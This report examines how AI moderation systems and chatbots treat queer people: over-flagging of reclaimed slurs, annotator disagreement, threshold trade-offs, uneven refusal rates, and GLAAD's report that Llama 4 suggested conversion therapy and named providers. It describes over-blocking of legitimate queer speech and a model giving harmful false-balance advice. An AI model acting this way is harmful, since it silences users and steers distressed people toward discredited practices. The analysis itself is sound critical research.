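One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The comparison is somewhat unfair because its developers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Calling a post a "harmful request" also differs from calling its slur derogatory. But a platform that used WildGuard this way would still block all of these posts.

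There is a little evidence about Qwen3Guard, a newer system released in 2025. Stranisci and colleagues tested it and two other moderation models on web text, and all three models' verdicts correlated with those of a blocklist of sexual words that ignores context. The models could also be reacting to individual words, but it could equally be that both methods detect genuinely sexual text. The correlation therefore doesn't show how often Qwen3Guard misjudges queer speech.

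### When community members disagree

An obvious remedy is to have queer people label the training data. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, selected the 300 posts used in the later audit from Twitter and existing datasets. They asked members of the targeted communities to label the posts, and found that these annotators often disagreed. Six LGBTQIA+ annotators labelled the 100 posts with the anti-gay slur. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which again runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was low on every question:

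| Question about the anti-gay slur | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 |
| Should a moderation system report it, if an outsider wrote it? | 0.24 |
| Should a moderation system report it, if an insider wrote it? | 0.17 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 |

Some disagreement came from missing context. In several posts, the word was British slang for a cigarette. Interviews with seven annotators across the three communities suggested that personal history with a word also contributed.

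The annotators in the 2024 study agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.80 for texts by insiders. They worked from a detailed definition of harm, whereas Chance and colleagues deliberately gave their annotators no training. Better instructions may therefore produce more consistent labels, but some of that consistency could come from the researchers' definition rather than a view the community shares.

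The annotators' low agreement also affects the 2026 audit, which compared each system with their majority vote. Replacing one of the six annotators could change many of the majority labels, and no system can match such labels reliably. It would be useful to compare each system's agreement with the majority to a single annotator's agreement with the other five.

The disagreement doesn't fully account for the detectors' errors. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's score for each post with the share of annotators who wanted it reported. For the racist slur, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was an insider and 0.14 if not, so the scores matched annotators' views much better on outsiders' posts. For the anti-gay slur, the differences were 0.31 and 0.30. Perspective's scores matched queer annotators' views poorly whoever the author was, so the mismatch wasn't caused by treating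 authors as straight.

Developers could train a detector to predict what share of the community would object to a post, instead of giving a single yes or no. A platform could then send posts that divide the community to a human moderator. None of these studies tested this approach on reclaimed queer slurs.

### What a looser threshold lets through

Most detectors give each post a score, and the platform removes posts that score above a threshold it chooses. If it raises the threshold, it removes fewer harmless posts but leaves up more abuse, much of it aimed at queer people. Suppose the company in the first example raises its threshold so that the detector flags 60% of abusive posts, down from 90%, and 20% of harmless ones, down from 60%.

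| Effect of the higher threshold | General platform | Queer forum |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts spared | 80 | 360 |
| Additional abusive posts let through | 240 | 30 |

On the forum, the change spares twelve harmless posts for each additional abusive one it lets through, while on the general platform it lets through three abusive posts for each harmless one it spares. A company could reasonably set different thresholds for the two, although even on the forum someone has to read those 30 posts.

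Changing the written policy can have a similar effect. When Chance and Chang revised the hate speech policy given to Google's ShieldGemma to permit reclaimed language, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more likely to miss real abuse. Even the improved F1 was lower than the 0.74 that labelling every post as reclaimed would have given, because about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

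Defining reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3.1. The models' explanations repeated the wording of the definitions whatever the label. A definition can change a model's labels without improving its interpretation of the post. Platforms should test any new wording on both abusive and harmless posts.

### Guarded answers from chatbots

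Chatbots have their own safeguards, which can make them refuse a request or answer defensively. *Guardrails, not Guidance* (Tint, 2025) examines how seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, respond to queer slang and to heteronormative language, which treats being straight and cisgender as the default.

For the first test, Tint used 500 social media posts and 1,398 pairs of equivalent questions, with one question in each pair more heteronormative than the other. A classifier scored the models' answers for 28 emotional labels. Heteronormative questions drew slightly more neutral answers in six of the seven models, and some of these answers began with a disclaimer or refusal. Tint concludes that heteronormative language triggers safety mechanisms. But in one of the examples, a model refused to explain why people hate Hillary Clinton, which probably has more to do with the word "hate" than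 with assumptions about gender.

For the second test, Tint used vectors that represent meaning to measure how close 500 pairs of ordinary questions were to a list of 57 slang terms. In all seven models, questions closer to the list got answers with more negative and less positive emotion. This is weak evidence of bias against queer slang, because the questions came from a general website and most of them probably contained no queer slang, while the list includes widely used words such as "toxic" and "chic". Tint also acknowledges that the models might respond the same way to any slang. The study measured the tone of the answers, so it doesn't show that queer slang makes chatbots refuse more often.

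Refusals can also protect groups unequally. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked models to write harmful content about different groups and found that refusal rates varied with the target's sexual orientation and other characteristics. Making a chatbot refuse less often overall could therefore leave a poorly protected group even more exposed.

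Safeguards could also treat queer users differently in sexual conversations, but most research on these conversations has examined other questions. In a 2025 paper published by Queer in AI, an organisation of queer AI researchers, Leto, Vásquez and colleagues analysed about 38,000 user messages to ChatGPT from conversations flagged as sexual. They checked whether words for queer people appeared in similar contexts to words for objects, vermin or moral disgust. Queer terms were less closely associated with objects and vermin than neutral words such as "person" were, and the results for disgust were mixed.

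The researchers removed ChatGPT's replies, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT refused queer users more often. The study also relied on OpenAI's moderation system to decide which conversations were sexual. If that system wrongly flagged ordinary conversations about queer people, the sample would include them, and its language could look less dehumanising than the language in the conversations that were actually sexual.

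### Is AI suppressing queer content?

QueerAF's *AI systems are censoring queer content and reducing LGBTQIA+ visibility* (October 2026) makes the broader claim that AI systems have started to block the word "queer" because of its history as a slur, but cites no study for this. The 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt the claim, since "queer" was not among the three words that the language models rated most harmful.

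QueerAF cites Gillespie's *Generative AI and the politics of visibility* (2024) on reduced visibility. In spring 2023, Gillespie repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Google Bard and two versions of Microsoft's Bing for a love story without specifying the characters' gender or sexuality. One of the 198 stories was clearly about a queer couple, and three ended with a character's death. A second prompt, about a couple whose parents object to their marriage, produced 200 stories. One was clearly about a queer couple, and it was the only story in which the parents objected because of the couple's sexuality.

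This is striking evidence that queer couples are missing from the models' stories, though the models are now very old. It doesn't show censorship, because nobody asked for a queer story and no system blocked one. Absence and censorship need different remedies, because loosening a moderation filter would not add queer couples to a chatbot's stories, and adding them would not restore a wrongly deleted post.

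The concern about wrongful removal has better support, some of it from people's own accounts. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a scenario in which a system removes sexually explicit images from social media. They expected it to remove too many images by drag performers, transgender creators and queer sex workers, who could lose income. They also said that creators learn to censor themselves, and that unclear policies make it hard to contest a removal.

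Four people discussing a scenario can't establish how often any of this happens. Platforms could help by publishing how many removed posts containing each identity word they restore on appeal. Those figures would still leave out people who don't appeal because they expect to lose, and posts that people decide not to write.

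## Llama 4 and advice on conversion therapy

In April 2025, GLAAD reported that Llama 4, Meta's new language model, had suggested conversion therapy when asked for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction". Conversion therapy is any practice that tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. About two weeks earlier, Meta had announced that it wanted Llama to present both sides of contentious issues, and GLAAD criticised the answer as false balance. The evidence shows that the model gave harmful advice, but it doesn't establish why.

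### What GLAAD asked and what the model answered

The prompts came from GLAAD staff, who were testing the model after Meta's announcement. Some retellings describe a parent whose child has just come out. In GLAAD's 2026 framework, that parent is only a hypothetical example of someone such advice could harm, and the actual prompt was about "unwanted same-sex attraction". Promoters of conversion therapy use this phrase, but so do people distressed about being gay.

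Jenni Olson, who runs GLAAD's social media safety programme, gave the fullest account in a July 2026 interview, *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*. Llama 4's first answer described conversion therapy as harmful and recommended support such as the Trevor Project. But the second and third answers presented conversion therapy as an option and pointed to "ex-gay" organisations. One answer read, "If you're looking for specific therapeutic approaches, some individuals explore: Conversion therapy."

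A GLAAD post quoted in The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* adds that the model recommended several providers. Gay Express' *Meta Under Fire After AI Recommends ‘Conversion Therapy’* reports that the response also included a warning that many professionals criticise conversion therapy because of its potential harm.

Olson didn't give the wording of the second and third prompts, which makes the answers harder to interpret. If they were follow-up questions asking for more specific help, their wording may have led the model to those answers. If they instead repeated the first prompt in new chats, the answers may have differed only because chatbots generate text partly at random. GLAAD described "a series of tests" without saying how many it ran, so we can't tell how often the model gave this advice.

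It is also unclear which product GLAAD used, because its post refers both to Llama 4 and to Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced that people could use Meta AI with Llama 4 in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram Direct, and on the web. GLAAD probably used Meta AI through one of these services, where Meta could add its own instructions to the model.

Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), the first news report of the finding, doesn't quote any reply from Meta to GLAAD. In the 2026 interview, Olson said GLAAD didn't know whether Meta's AI still gave such answers. Anyone can download Llama 4 and repeat the test, but the results might differ without the instructions and tools Meta AI had in April 2025.

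GLAAD argues that the answer violated Meta's own policies, and its *2025 Social Media Safety Index* (2025) quotes a rule against content "explicitly providing or offering to provide" services that aim to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. A chatbot that mentions such a service isn't clearly offering to provide it. But the rule also applies to advertisements, so Meta's chatbot was recommending the kind of provider that can't advertise on Meta's platforms.

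Medical organisations overwhelmingly reject conversion therapy. GLAAD reports that all major US medical and mental health organisations have condemned it, while PolitiFact says "most major medical organizations" have. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its diagnostic manual in 1973, and the World Health Organization removed it from its classification of diseases in 1990. A United Nations expert concluded in 2020 that conversion therapy can amount to torture. The model's warning that "many professionals" object understated how widely the profession rejects the practice. Unlike many of the medical errors described earlier, this error didn't depend on a patient's symptoms.

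### Four possible causes

The advice could have come from the training corpus, Meta's aim of political balance, web search or the way the user framed the question.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Meta's description of its training data as a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts. Some of this text probably promotes conversion therapy. Even a small amount of such text could affect an answer if the user's wording resembles it.

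Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages about therapy and homosexuality, and promoters of conversion therapy wrote 50 of them. The phrase "unwanted same-sex attraction" appears on 40 of the promoters' pages and 60 of the other 950. So promoters wrote 5% of all the pages but 40% of the pages with the phrase. A model trained on this corpus would be much more likely to write like a promoter after "unwanted same-sex attraction" than after "I think I'm gay".

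When Meta announced Llama 4, it claimed that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics. The company wanted Llama to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and respond to different viewpoints without passing judgement. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean half as often.

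Neither figure measures accuracy. Answering a question about same-sex attraction with a list of conversion therapists lowers the refusal rate as much as a correct answer would. Meta could therefore have improved both figures while making the model's advice to gay users worse.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* also suggests instructions for developers who build on Llama 4. These tell the model never to lecture people to be more inclusive, not to refuse political prompts, and to avoid phrases such as "it's unethical to". A model that followed them might give weaker warnings, but there is no evidence that Meta AI used them. The answer GLAAD received had the two-sided form that Meta described, since it mentioned both some people who explore the therapy and many professionals who criticise it. However, a model that wasn't designed to present both sides could have given the same answer.

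If Meta AI searched the web before answering, it could have found the providers there, but GLAAD's accounts of its tests don't establish whether it did. Just Tech's *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries* describes a similar problem at Google, where an AI summary about the long-term effects of transitioning cited the American College of Pediatricians, a group that promotes conversion therapy.

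The user's word "unwanted" presents the attraction as a problem to solve, and a model trained to be helpful may offer ways to get rid of it instead of questioning whether it needs to change. The effect of this wording is hard to separate from the effect of the training data, because the user's words affect the answer through what the model has learned to associate with them.

The good first answer makes one explanation unlikely, namely that the model simply didn't know conversion therapy was harmful. It doesn't distinguish between the four causes, and several may have contributed. Researchers could test them separately:

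| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The base model's continuations of "unwanted same-sex attraction" and of neutral wording | The phrase leads to more text promoting conversion therapy |
| Political balance | Llama 4 with and without instructions to avoid taking sides | It suggests conversion therapy more often with them |
| Search results | Meta AI with search on and off | It names providers only with search on |
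| User's framing | The original prompt and "I'm gay and unhappy about it" | It suggests conversion therapy mainly after the original prompt |

Each test would need many repetitions, because the answers vary. The test of political balance would also miss anything Meta changed during training. Running GLAAD's prompts on Llama 3.3 would show whether the problem was new, but Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 differ in too many ways to attribute a change to Meta's political aims. Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told Axios that the public knows little about what goes into this later stage of training.

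### Answers that change with religion or country

Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural challenges in generative AI*, tested the influence of context more systematically. They gave homophobic statements to ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard and varied what the prompts revealed about the user's culture or religion. Both chatbots changed their answers significantly, including the amount and kind of support they gave LGBTQ people. ChatGPT tended towards cultural relativism, the view that the values of all cultures deserve equal respect. Bard emphasised human rights more and gave more support.

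The study is better evidence than GLAAD's test that context can change an answer, because the researchers varied the context deliberately. The difference between the chatbots also suggests that developers can influence how much a model defers to a user's presumed values. But both chatbots are long out of date, and making a homophobic statement is different from asking for help. The study therefore makes the framing explanation for Llama 4 more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

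A chatbot can reasonably adapt its practical advice to the user's country or religion, though the medical evidence is the same everywhere. More than 60 countries criminalise same-sex relationships, according to GLAAD, and a gay person in one of them may need advice about who could read their messages. A religious user might ask how to live by a faith that forbids same-sex relationships. The chatbot could discuss celibacy or suggest talking to other gay believers without implying that therapy can change the person's orientation.

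Vicsek and colleagues argue that any attempt to make chatbots more culturally diverse should rest on fundamental human rights. Otherwise, a chatbot that adapts to the majority view in a country may fail the queer people who live there. The experiment illustrates this ethical argument but can't prove it.

### The dispute over political neutrality

Meta's concern about political bias has some basis, since GLAAD's own framework cites research that found ideological slant in several popular models. The direction of the slant is less clear. Axios cites a 2023 study in which an earlier Llama model gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models tested. Meta says web text makes models lean left, while GLAAD says it makes them biased against LGBTQ people. Both could be right, because web text can lean in different directions on different issues, such as taxation and homosexuality.

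Critics doubted Meta's motives. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Axios that the company was making overtures to the Trump administration. Jesse Dodge, who led the C4 audit, questioned why Meta would advertise fewer refusals, since he considers refusals important to a usable model. EDGE Media Network's *Meta Appoints Anti-DEI Figure Robby Starbuck as AI Bias Advisor* reports that, as part of a lawsuit settlement, Meta later appointed Starbuck, a campaigner against diversity programmes, to advise on political bias. His appointment came after GLAAD's test, so it can't explain the model's answers.

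In the June 2026 framework, GLAAD's chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes, "Neutrality is no longer an option." GLAAD wants developers to consult LGBTQ organisations early, train models on data that reflects LGBTQ lives, and prioritise sources grounded in medical consensus and human rights standards. It also wants people, not software, to make the final content moderation decisions when harm is possible.

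In GO Magazine's *AI Is Failing LGBTQ+ People by Recommending Conversion Therapy*, Leanna Garfield of GLAAD explains that the emphasis is on training because thousands of applications rely on a few models, so a single bias learned in training could spread widely. The experiments on bias transfer suggest that such spread is more likely when developers only prompt a model than when they retrain it.

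GLAAD argues that following medical consensus isn't political bias. This argument is convincing for conversion therapy, where the consensus is strong and the advice could hurt someone. It is less useful for other parts of the framework, because medical consensus can't determine, for example, how a novel should portray a lesbian or whether a religious objection to same-sex marriage is hateful.

Conservative critics see GLAAD's approach as a demand for censorship. Segrest (2026) makes this charge in the headline of *Promoters of homosexuality insist AI censor ‘homophobia’ but allow ‘gay’ expression*. GLAAD does want platforms to act against anti-LGBTQ hate and to remove legitimate queer speech less often. It can reasonably reply that attacking a group is different from talking about one's own life. The critics' concern is more serious when the rules are vague, because a ban on misinformation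 could expand from false medical claims to unpopular moral beliefs. Automated moderation already blocks too many posts by queer people, and it could misjudge sincere religious posts too.

The charge is much weaker in the Llama 4 case because GLAAD objected to a chatbot recommending conversion therapy, not explaining it. A chatbot can describe what the practice involves, why some religious groups support it and why medical organisations reject it without directing a distressed person to a provider.

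The US government has also entered the dispute as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires developers not to deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless users ask for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on including these principles in federal contracts. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public, though a company may prefer not to maintain a separate model for the government.

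These principles don't require a model to suggest conversion therapy, and truth-seeking is a good reason to report the medical consensus. Questions about transgender people are harder because the order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology and lists "transgenderism" among the related concepts. PolitiFact reports that most major US medical associations affirm that being transgender is not a mental health disorder. A developer might worry that an agency would treat this statement as ideological, even though leaving it out would make a model's answer less accurate.
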